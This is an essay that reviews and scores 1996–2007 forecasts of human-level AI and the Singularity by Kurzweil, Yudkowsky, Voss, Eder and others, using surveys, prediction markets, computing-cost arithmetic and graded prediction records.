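Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., made the boldest forecasts near the end of the period. Voss (2006) was convinced that artificial general intelligence would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six years, or 2009 to 2012. He thought that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He expected such a system to become far more capable within months of its creation, so his date for superintelligence was close to his date for human-level AI.

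Voss repeated the forecast in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, quotes him as saying that AIs would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years and "quite likely" in less than five. Those deadlines, 2017 and 2012, were almost the same as the ones he gave in 2006. His forecast was unusually early even for that conference. Kurzweil, who spoke by video link, expected AIs before 2030, and Bailey introduced the conference by asking what a super-smart AI might do with humans "by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest". Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating and pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century.

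In a discussion that list members came across in June 2002, Ian Pearson, the resident futurist at British Telecom, said that he had designed a prototype that could turn out to be 50 billion times as clever as a person, and that his target date was 2010. Elsewhere he had written that computers would catch up with people in overall intelligence by 2015 and greatly exceed human knowledge by 2020, so Finney suspected a transcription error. Finney guessed that the 50 billion figure referred to the eventual limit of the device and 2010 to an early version. He also reviewed Pearson's timeline of other inventions and judged that only about a third of those due in 2002 and 2003 were coming true, most of them as demonstrations or small projects.

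Academic writers gave later dates and made weaker claims about them. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. He explained in a 2008 postscript that there could also be a case against this, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Lists of predictions that give 2033 as the date he expected therefore misstate his view.

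Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, argued that human-level AI "might well" appear within the next half century and concluded that nobody was entitled to dismiss the possibility. He also reported that several leading researchers in AI and robotics had recently published books and articles arguing that it would arrive within fifty years. According to AI Impacts, Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had estimated the computing power of the brain, predicted in 2009 that machines would rival human intelligence well before 2050, much as he had in a 1988 book.

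Hanson dated a different event, a jump in the growth rate of the world economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he suggested from historical trends that the economy might switch to much faster growth around 2150, unless some new technology brought the change forward. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he found that the pattern of past accelerations "weakly suggests" an earlier change, within the next century, to a period of growth in which the economy would double in days.

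In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians that he had basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century, and he seems to have been surprised by his own forecast. He had been a critic of the idea, but had pointed out in an earlier exchange that he never said the Singularity wouldn't happen. He had complained that its supporters had not made clear what it was or given a coherent argument for it.

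Some of the longest horizons came from inside AI research. Ireson-Paine's *Consciousness is not a Window* reproduces an interview from Stewart Brand's *The Media Lab* (1987), published nine years before Clemmensen's forecast. Brand asked Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, when machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence. Minsky answered, "Between 100 and 500 years." He still took the possibility seriously, and worried that a machine might fill the universe with styrofoam because it had some mistaken idea about what the cosmos needed.

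### Surveys and prediction markets

The dates that a few forecasters chose to publish cannot show what most technologists believed. Surveys are better evidence, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes three from these years, but they were small or informal, and each covered a different event.

| Survey | People | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | The computing power and knowledge exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
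| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years away |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer project there that launched AI as a field. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of the participants who answered an informal poll said that it would take more than fifty years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would never happen. That leaves at most 18% who expected it by 2056.

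The poll probably makes AI researchers look more sceptical than they were. Many respondents may have been students, and "every aspect of human intelligence" could include consciousness, which someone might rule out but still expect machines to do all human work. The pioneers at the conference were divided. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge, another veteran of the 1956 project, did not expect it by then, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Many people disagreed when Kurzweil told the conference it could be confident that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years.

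The people in the Bainbridge survey had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might come together. They were used to thinking about future technology, but few worked on AI. In 2005, their median date of 2085 was eighty years away, twice as far as the date Kurzweil gave that year for the Singularity.

Bruce Klein's survey is the one most likely to have reached enthusiasts. Klein worked at the time for the Singularity Institute and for Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a later poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. He put the question online to people he called "friends". AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that only about half of them gave a date before 2050.

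At the 2009 Singularity Summit, just after this period, a speaker asked the audience how many of them expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that about a fifth raised their hands and that the speaker was surprised so few did. A show of hands is a rough measure, but it is the most direct evidence of how common a ten-year horizon was among people keen enough to attend.

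People also traded on when the Feynman Grand Prize would be won. The prize was for building two devices with atomic precision: a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide, and a simple calculating device half that size. Finney had set up the market in 1996 at the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market. He thought that winning the prize would take nearly Singularity-level technology, or else would mean that the Singularity was very near. For its first couple of years the market's estimate was between the late 2020s and 2030. By March 2002 it had come down to 2018.

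A separate market at the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, ran from 1999 to 2001. Chris Hibbert reported prices that correspond to a 25–30% chance that someone would win the prize by 2010, 40–50% by 2015 and 65–75% by 2020. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of these ranges gives even odds by about 2016. Traders in both markets, who were probably friendlier to nanotechnology than most people, therefore put the prize about fifteen years ahead. The prices don't directly measure expectations about AI, because someone could build either an atomically precise robot arm or a superhuman mind without the other.

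### The dates side by side

The table leaves out Moravec and Minsky, who gave their dates before or after this period. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the table shows the equivalent calendar date.

| Who | When | Event | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen | 1996 | Singularity | By 2006 | Up to 10 |
| Yudkowsky | October 1997 | Singularity | 2008 most probable | 11 |
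| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | A case for arrival by 2033 | Up to 36 |
| Hanson | June 1998 | Much faster economic growth | About 2150 | About 150 |
| Hanson | March 2000 | Much faster economic growth | Within the next century | Up to 100 |
| Bostrom | 2000 | Human-level AI | Might well arrive by 2050 | Up to 50 |
| Worley, for Singularitarians | 2000 or later | Singularity | Before about 2030 | Up to 30 |
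| Spike Jones | October 2001 | Hard-takeoff Singularity | About 2051 | About 50 |
| Yudkowsky | October 2001 | Singularity | 2008–2010 most likely, 90% for 2005–2020 | 7–9 at the peak |
| Yudkowsky | January 2002 | Singularity | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | 3–18, more likely 6–13 |
| Ian Pearson | By June 2002 | Human-level AI | By 2015 | About 13 |
| Harvey Newstrom | July 2002 | Hard-takeoff Singularity | About 2027 | 25 |
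| Dani Eder | January 2003 | Singularity | 2015–2030 | 12–27 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | 40 |
| Voss | Early 2006 | Human-level AI | By 2016; his company's projection was 2009–2012 | Under 10; 3–6 |
| Voss, in Bailey | September 2007 | Human-level AI | Almost certainly by 2017, quite likely by 2012 | Under 10; under 5 |

The table has ten forecasters, not counting Worley, who reported the views of a group. Only three of them, Clemmensen, Yudkowsky and Voss, at some point put their deadline or most likely years within the next decade. Short horizons are also a minority among the five published analyses from 1996 to 2007 on AI Impacts' list, where only Voss's is under ten years. The list includes only forecasts backed by substantial reasoning and excludes arguments that AI is impossible.

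The dates differ partly because the forecasters were predicting different events. Hanson's dates are for a jump in economic growth, and Kurzweil's 2045 is for machine intelligence a billion times greater than humanity's. Either event could come well after the first machine as intelligent as a person. The other dates still range from 2006 to about 2051, which reflects disagreement about how hard it is to build such a machine.

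The forecasters were also not independent of one another. Fehlinger learned of the Singularity from one of Vinge's novels and became excited about it through Yudkowsky's website. Bostrom thanked both Finney and Hanson for comments on his two articles. Several of the forecasters settled on dates between 2008 and 2030, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never read each other's work.

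The lists also attracted believers, so even their "mainstream" was unusual. Fehlinger was excited by the idea of the Singularity but doubted the 2008 date because he expected computers to still be far too crude by then. He had tried to interest other programmers in the idea, with little success. The only person he had met face to face who thought about such things was a friend, Joe Fineman, who took it for granted that something would replace human beings within a thousand years.

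## The calculations behind the early dates

Most of the early dates rest on a guess about how much computing a mind needs and another about when that much will be affordable. Kurzweil extended a curve of computing prices, and Dani Eder compared the price of a computer with the cost of an engineer. Yudkowsky thought that better software would sharply reduce the computing needed, while Clemmensen thought the world already had enough computing power.

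Forecasters turn amounts of computing into years by counting doublings. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂10). If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, that takes about five years. A forecaster who learns that a mind needs ten times more computing than they thought would then have to move their date about five years later.

| Change in computing | Doublings | Years, if one takes 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
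|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 13.3 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| A billion times | 29.9 | 29.9 | 44.8 | 59.8 |

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, two people whose estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ by a factor of a thousand will name dates only about fifteen years apart. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more the further ahead the date is.

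### Kurzweil's route to 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In his 2005 book he used 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what a brain does, and 10¹⁹ for one that imitates every neuron in detail. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each make 10²⁶ for the whole of humanity. From there, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, the argument runs:

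1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, up from $10¹¹ in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers therefore supply 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so a year's new computers supply 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.
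5. Kurzweil judges that this is enough to transform human life, and dates the Singularity to 2045.

The computing that $1,000 buys has to grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which means 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which allows for specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. Even from that starting point, computing has to double every eight months.

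He expected such speeds because he thought the doubling time was shrinking. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain this, he assumed that the power of computers is proportional to W, people's knowledge of how to build them, and that computers add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. Then dW/dt = kW, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at rate n, the equation becomes dW/dt = keⁿᵗW, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

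The 2045 date depends heavily on that acceleration. Kurzweil's fitted formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and reaches 10²⁶ in about 2049. That increase requires 55 doublings, which would take until 2055 at a constant rate of one per year, or until about 2083 at one every 18 months.

So far the acceleration has not happened. In October 2022 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 4090, at $1,599. It does about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, roughly a hundredth of the formula's value for that year. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which the card does several times faster, but not a hundred times faster. The ordinary figure implies that computing speed per dollar has doubled about every 18 months since 2000, more slowly than Kurzweil reported for the 1990s.

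Critics in 2005 were more worried that growth would stop altogether. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, pointed out that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. Kurzweil's answer was that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Tyler Emerson defended him in the comments on Quiggin's review, citing a century of growth through five kinds of hardware and physical limits that were still immensely far away. Another commenter replied that if growth has to end somewhere, a long run of it doesn't show when. But even Emerson thought that such trends had "a lot more qualitative than quantitative utility" for predicting when the Singularity might come, a large concession given that the forecast was for a specific year.

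### Hardware or software?

Even a computer as powerful as a brain needs software. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in his Edge talk *The Singularity* he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial half of his forecast. He expected it to come from studying the brain, about ten years after the hardware. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts notes that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the ten-year gap is a guess.

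Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves attacked this half of the argument in a 2011 essay. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that people could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Data about the brain could therefore double every year while understanding barely improved. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their further claim that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer consists of billions of identical transistors.

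A week later Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, because the essay cited only the 2001 article and did not answer the book's arguments. In the book, Kurzweil addresses complexity by pointing out that the cerebellum repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, and that much of the brain's fine wiring starts out random and organises itself through learning. An engineer would then have to work out only the general plan and the learning rules. This is a good reply to the point about transistors, but it does not show that anyone would find the rules by 2029. AI Impacts concluded that neither side had measured progress in brain science well enough to settle the matter.

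Emerson mentioned in 2005 that Japan was planning a supercomputer for 2011 that would perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Japan's K computer reached that speed on time. It matched Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody knew how to write software that would make it think like a person.

The software that later worked best came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, not from brain scans. The training produces the network's detailed structure, much as Kurzweil said of the brain. But engineers did not need what Allen and Greaves had called a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition", in extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*. The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 were built from scratch, the route Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from completing.

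Training also gets around an older objection from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he complained that software "breaks before it bends", and that researchers had made a fetish of Moore's law and neglected understanding. He had hand-written programs in mind. A trained network is a statistical model that copes much better with untidy input. It also improves with more computing power, so Moore's law turned out to help with software too.

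Kurzweil was right that computing power was important, but he tracked its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year (a doubling every five months). If hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.6 a year (a doubling every 18 months), the remaining factor of about three has to come from buying more chips and running them for longer. At the fivefold rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, compared with about fifteen from hardware improvements alone. None of the early calculations allowed for companies spending so much on a single system.

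### When a machine undercuts an engineer

Eder's calculation, the simplest of the four, estimates when a computer will do design work more cheaply than a person. In January 2003 Eder put the brain's computing power at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, so the range is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, which includes Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. Eder estimated that a computer working as fast as one engineer, around the clock, would be worth about $3 million. That sum is reasonable because such a machine works more than four times as many hours as a full-time engineer. In seven years it does about thirty years of engineering, worth $3 million at $100,000 a year.

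Dividing $3 million by the two brain estimates gives break-even prices of $30,000 and $30 per teraflop. Eder estimated that computers would reach the higher price in five years and the lower one in twenty. The two prices differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and the dates by fifteen years, so he was evidently assuming 18 months per doubling and a 2003 price of about $300,000 per teraflop. He then added seven years for people to put the machines to use, which gave a range of 2015 to 2030.

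The width of that range comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. With Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶, the break-even price is $300 per teraflop. Computers should have reached that price in 2018, and the Singularity would follow in 2025.

Eder's price forecast was good. The Nvidia card of 2022 cost about $19 per teraflop. A complete computer costs more than its graphics card, but even the $30 threshold had been reached or nearly reached by 2023, as he expected.

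Hardware reached that price, but this did not produce a machine engineer. Eder compared hardware alone with people who already know how to design things, so his calculation gives the date when a machine engineer would pay for itself if someone had the software. It also omits the cost of training. A modern AI system needs an enormous amount of computing before it can do any work, and its owner recovers that cost by running many copies.

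The seven years were also a guess. Michael LaTorra, who replied to Eder on the list, thought the next generation of machines might become productive much faster than personal computers had. He cited a program that had already "reinvented" 15 patented inventions, some on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors. But a commenter on *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005) observed that chips good enough for digital mobile phones existed long before the phones became common, because companies still had to build factories and networks and learn how to run them.

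Quiggin himself argues that the effect of cheaper computing on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If it is above one, a 10% fall in price leads people to buy over 10% more, and computing takes a growing share of the economy. Growth could then approach the pace of Moore's law, perhaps 70% a year, as happened in digital communications after about 1990. If the elasticity is below one, computers do much the same things as before for almost nothing, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. Only a value very close to one produces the familiar 3% growth.

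In 2005 Quiggin thought the figure was slightly above one. He was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but he thought very rapid growth was possible enough to be worth planning for. When he reposted the review in 2012, he saw little need to change it.

One of his readers objected that elasticity is a result of what computers can do. If computers can take over almost any job, people will buy more and more of them and the elasticity will be high, so measuring it today does not show what computers will be able to do later. The growth in AI training supports the objection. Companies now buy far more computing than one would expect from the fall in price alone, because neural networks gave them a profitable use for it that hardly existed in 2005.

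### A software breakthrough

In January 2001 Yudkowsky explained why he had moved his date from 2025 to 2008. Mainly, he no longer thought humanity would have to pool its computers to create a seed AI, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary PCs. He had also cut his estimate of the computing needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

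Yudkowsky based the reduction on the speed of neurons. They work at about 200 steps per second, far too slowly to do a long calculation one step at a time. He thought the brain makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at once to finish in a single step what a fast processor could do in sequence. He wrote that a spreadsheet running on 200-hertz chips would also need massive parallel power.

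If computing power doubles every 18 months, cutting the requirement by three orders of magnitude makes the date 15 years earlier, and cutting it by four makes it 20 years earlier. Subtracting those from 2025 gives 2010 and 2005, with 2008 roughly in the middle. Yudkowsky had previously associated 2025 with 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the cut reduced his requirement to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, at or below the bottom of Eder's range.

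The calculation fits the change in date suspiciously well. Yudkowsky did not set it out himself, and he had already named 2008 in 1997, using a different method. He also gave other reasons in 2001, such as unexpectedly fast progress in nanotechnology. Another was that he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to expect a state pension, and started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The answer to the second question should be an early date even if the evidence has not changed, because someone planning ahead has to allow for the Singularity arriving sooner than expected.

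The slowness of neurons does not by itself mean that a faster machine needs fewer operations, because a task can take the same number whether a machine does them all at once or one after another. The faster machine would need fewer only if the brain's parallel method is wasteful, for instance if it works out many possible answers when a serial program would work out just the one it needs. That may be true for some tasks, but Yudkowsky offered no measurement to support a factor of 1,000.

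Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked him where he had written any of this up, and whether there was evidence or peer review. He answered that he had said he *thought* he knew how to build a seed AI, not that he had a finished design, money or engineers. On the neurons, he said that he was not making a career out of the argument, and that his responsibility was to pick the best argument he had and make his best guess. That is a fair way to form a private opinion, but it meant that about seventeen years of the forecast depended on an unpublished design and an untested estimate.

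The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that anyone could make such an estimate. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, he compared human-level AI to the hardest problems in mathematics. He argued that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that probably had to be settled first, and that even great mathematicians had been unable to say how far they were from a solution. Forced to guess, he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

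Yudkowsky, who by then also thought Moore's law was useless for timing AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to reach the goal as evidence that it was distant. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, and that powered flight looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away. This is a good argument against "centuries or millennia", but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's own forecast of 2008, because someone who can't tell how far away a discovery is can't tell that it is close.

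There is now good evidence about how much computing better software can save. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. That is more than the 10,000-fold saving Yudkowsky imagined, so savings on that scale are possible.

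But the efficiency gains depend on having a lot of computing. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and replaced its modern components one at a time to see how much more computing it needed. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding innovations they had not tested, they estimated that the total gain for small systems was less than 100-fold.

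They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, and its advantage kept growing with scale. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Most of it came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest network had only 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

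Eleven years of innovations by a whole research field therefore gave someone with a cluster of PCs less than the hundredfold gain that Moore's law delivers in ten years. Companies got the thousandfold gain only if they could also afford thousands of times more computing. An undiscovered method might still do better on small machines, but Yudkowsky's date depended on his having already found one.

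### A breakthrough without warning

In January 2002 Clemmensen described what he called the "phase change" model, which needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. In this model, people have already built a "substrate" of computers with enough resources for a superintelligence, and only a single breakthrough is missing. An individual or a small group could make it without warning, and the breakthrough needed gets smaller as the substrate improves.

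Clemmensen's view in 1996 was a little different. He preferred a partnership between people and computers because it needed no conceptual breakthrough in the study of the mind. Developers could build it from useful pieces, such as decision-support software and animated displays of data, which a person would control with a joystick and a microphone. Others could check that prediction, because the pieces should have become visibly more powerful each year, whereas under the phase-change version everything could look normal until the last day.

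A model like this is hard to disprove, because neither a year without a breakthrough nor slow progress in AI contradicts it. It becomes testable once someone specifies the chance of a breakthrough each year. Suppose a reader in 2002 thought the model was equally likely to be right or wrong, and took it to mean a 20% chance each year. If the model was right, the chance of ten years without a breakthrough was 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. After those ten years, the reader's confidence in the model should have dropped from 50% to about 10%. With a 1% chance each year, it would have dropped only to 47%. Clemmensen's ten-year deadline implied a high yearly chance, and because he also thought the necessary breakthrough was shrinking, each year without one should have counted more heavily against the model than the year before.

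A more direct test is to run today's algorithms on the computing power of 1996 or 2002. If that hardware was sufficient and only an idea was missing, a better idea should make a small machine far more capable. Gundlach and colleagues came close to this test in experiments with small networks and found modest gains. The ideas that mattered most needed far more computing power than any group had in 2002.

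*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this into a simple, deliberately extreme model. Let T be the computing used for training and A the quality of the algorithms. Capability is A × T, up to a maximum of T². With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing until there is more computing. In this model, even a brilliant discovery produces no sudden jump in capability unless the computing needed to exploit it is already there.

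The same work offers another explanation for why algorithms have depended on scale. Computing budgets were rising quickly, so researchers looked for methods that would work well on large systems. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have looked harder for methods that suit small ones, and nobody knows what they would have found. Clemmensen's model remains possible in that form, and it has more in its favour now than when he proposed it, because a breakthrough could exploit computers vastly more powerful than those of 2002.

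## How the dated forecasts turned out

By December 2026, every forecast that put the Singularity before 2020 had failed. Vinge's window runs to the end of 2030, and Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, have not yet arrived. AI has improved so much that human-level AI by 2029 no longer looks far-fetched, but no existing system meets these forecasters' definitions of the Singularity.

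### Deadlines that have passed

Clemmensen's date of 2006 is the easiest to check because he described the event in such detail, including a takeover of factories within three weeks. Nothing like that happened in 2006 or in the twenty years since.

Yudkowsky's forecast failed just as clearly, both for his most likely years, 2008 to 2015, and for his wider range, which ended in 2020. Ian Pearson forecast human-level AI for 2015 and Peter Voss for 2017 at the latest, and both were wrong. All of these forecasts would fail under a looser definition too. By 2020, no machine had matched people across nearly all intellectual work, let alone far surpassed them. Nobody had enhanced a human brain to superhuman intelligence, and the upheaval people expected from superintelligence had not come.

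Vinge's thirty-year estimate is harder to judge. *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006), a blog post, quotes his sentence that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Counted from 1993, the thirty years ended in 2023, when nobody could build such an intelligence, so the estimate looks wrong. But Vinge wrote about having the means, and if someone builds a superhuman machine in 2028 on computers from 2023, his defenders could say that at least the hardware was ready on time.

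### How to score a range

How badly a range misses depends on how much probability the forecaster left outside it. Yudkowsky's October 2001 forecast is one of the few from the period that can be given a log score, because he attached numbers to it, describing a curve "falling off to below 5% at 2005 and 2020".

Suppose his "below 5%" covers everything after 2020, including the possibility that the Singularity never happens. He then gave less than 5% to what actually happened, so his penalty is at least −ln(0.05), or 3.0. Someone who had given a 50% chance to no Singularity by 2020 gets a penalty of 0.69. The penalties differ by at least 2.3, or ln(10), because the more cautious forecaster gave the outcome at least ten times as much probability.

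If the Singularity had come in time, Yudkowsky would have scored about 0.05, which is 0.64 better than the 0.69 for a 50% forecast. But when wrong, a forecast as confident as his scores 2.3 worse than a 50% forecast, more than three times the possible gain. A forecaster who always says 95% has to be right about 78% of the time to do better than one who always says 50%.

"Below 5% at 2020" could also mean that the chance of a Singularity during 2020 alone was below 5%. If that chance was 4% and fell by a fifth every year afterward, the years after 2020 would hold 16% in total, and the penalty would be only 1.8. But in a message the next day, Yudkowsky gave 90% of the probability to 2005–2020. That leaves at most 10% for the years after 2020, so his penalty would be at least 2.3.

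The forecast failed even though its conditions were met. There was no nuclear war or violent campaign against technology, and the Singularity Institute existed throughout. Without an organised effort to bring the Singularity about, he would have extended the range only to 2025, which has also passed.

A forecast can get an interim score while its window is still open, though scoring Vinge's takes some guesswork because he gave no probabilities. Suppose "surprised" meant a 5% chance before 2005 and 5% after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years between. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a Singularity was then 5% plus four twenty-sixths of 90%, or about 19%, which gives an interim penalty of 1.7. Someone who had held this view since 1993 should now see a 73% chance of a Singularity in the four years that remain. That figure depends heavily on what Vinge meant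 by "surprised", and drops to 42% if he meant a 15% chance on each side.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's main dates have not yet passed, but he used the same method to make many shorter-range predictions, which other people have graded. Most of these predictions come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 himself, twice. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 of them and called 102, or 94%, correct or "essentially correct". Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

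Outside assessors were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A first group of nine chose true or weakly true in 42% of their judgements and false or weakly false in 46%. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50% and was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

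In 2020 a follow-up applied the same scale to Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements, which each person received in random order. They were asked to ignore how obvious a prediction was and to judge the world as it stood in 2019, before the pandemic moved schools and meetings online. More than half the judgements were plainly "false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. Only five statements got the same rating from everyone who judged them, and all five were rated false. Many of Kurzweil's wrong predictions came from expecting virtual reality to spread quickly.

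His accuracy therefore fell as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty, though different volunteers judged the two sets. Some readers suspected that he predicts the right developments but gets their timing wrong. If he is simply ten years too early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. In his 2002 bet, he was already forecasting human-level AI for 2029. The same corrections would move that date to 2039 or 2056.

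Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave Kurzweil his lowest score, finding 7% of the predictions on a Wikipedia list accurate. Luu was a strict marker, giving two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, 3% and 10%. Luu's criticism of how Kurzweil reached his predictions is more useful than the score. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual increase was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he had moved the date for that milestone from 2011 to 2029.

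#### The argument over wording

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from different readings of words such as "common". Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He defended this by pointing to phones in shirt pockets, music players that people wore as pins, and computers in hearing aids. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. When critics said that displays projecting images onto the eye had not arrived, he replied that he had never said they would be common.

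John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, criticized Kurzweil's predictions in IEEE Spectrum. In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to be built into clothing and surroundings. Rennie argued that if smartphones count as a disappearance, computers had already disappeared by the time of the talk, because many people in the audience could have been carrying one. The same test works well for other forecasts. If a loose reading makes a prediction true on the day it is made, the prediction contains almost no information about the future.

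Kurzweil had two fair complaints. The book made its predictions by decade, so a phone translation app that appeared a few months late should not count as a serious error. He also objected that critics picked out his failures. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored well over a hundred others. Armstrong's assessment avoids that bias because it covered every prediction, and it still found fewer than half of them accurate.

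The scores also depend on how the book is divided into predictions, and different people counted 108, 147 or 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first prediction false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only surprising claim was wrong. Nobody has a good estimate of what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored in 1999, so we can't tell how much of Kurzweil's score reflects skill and how much reflects obvious predictions.

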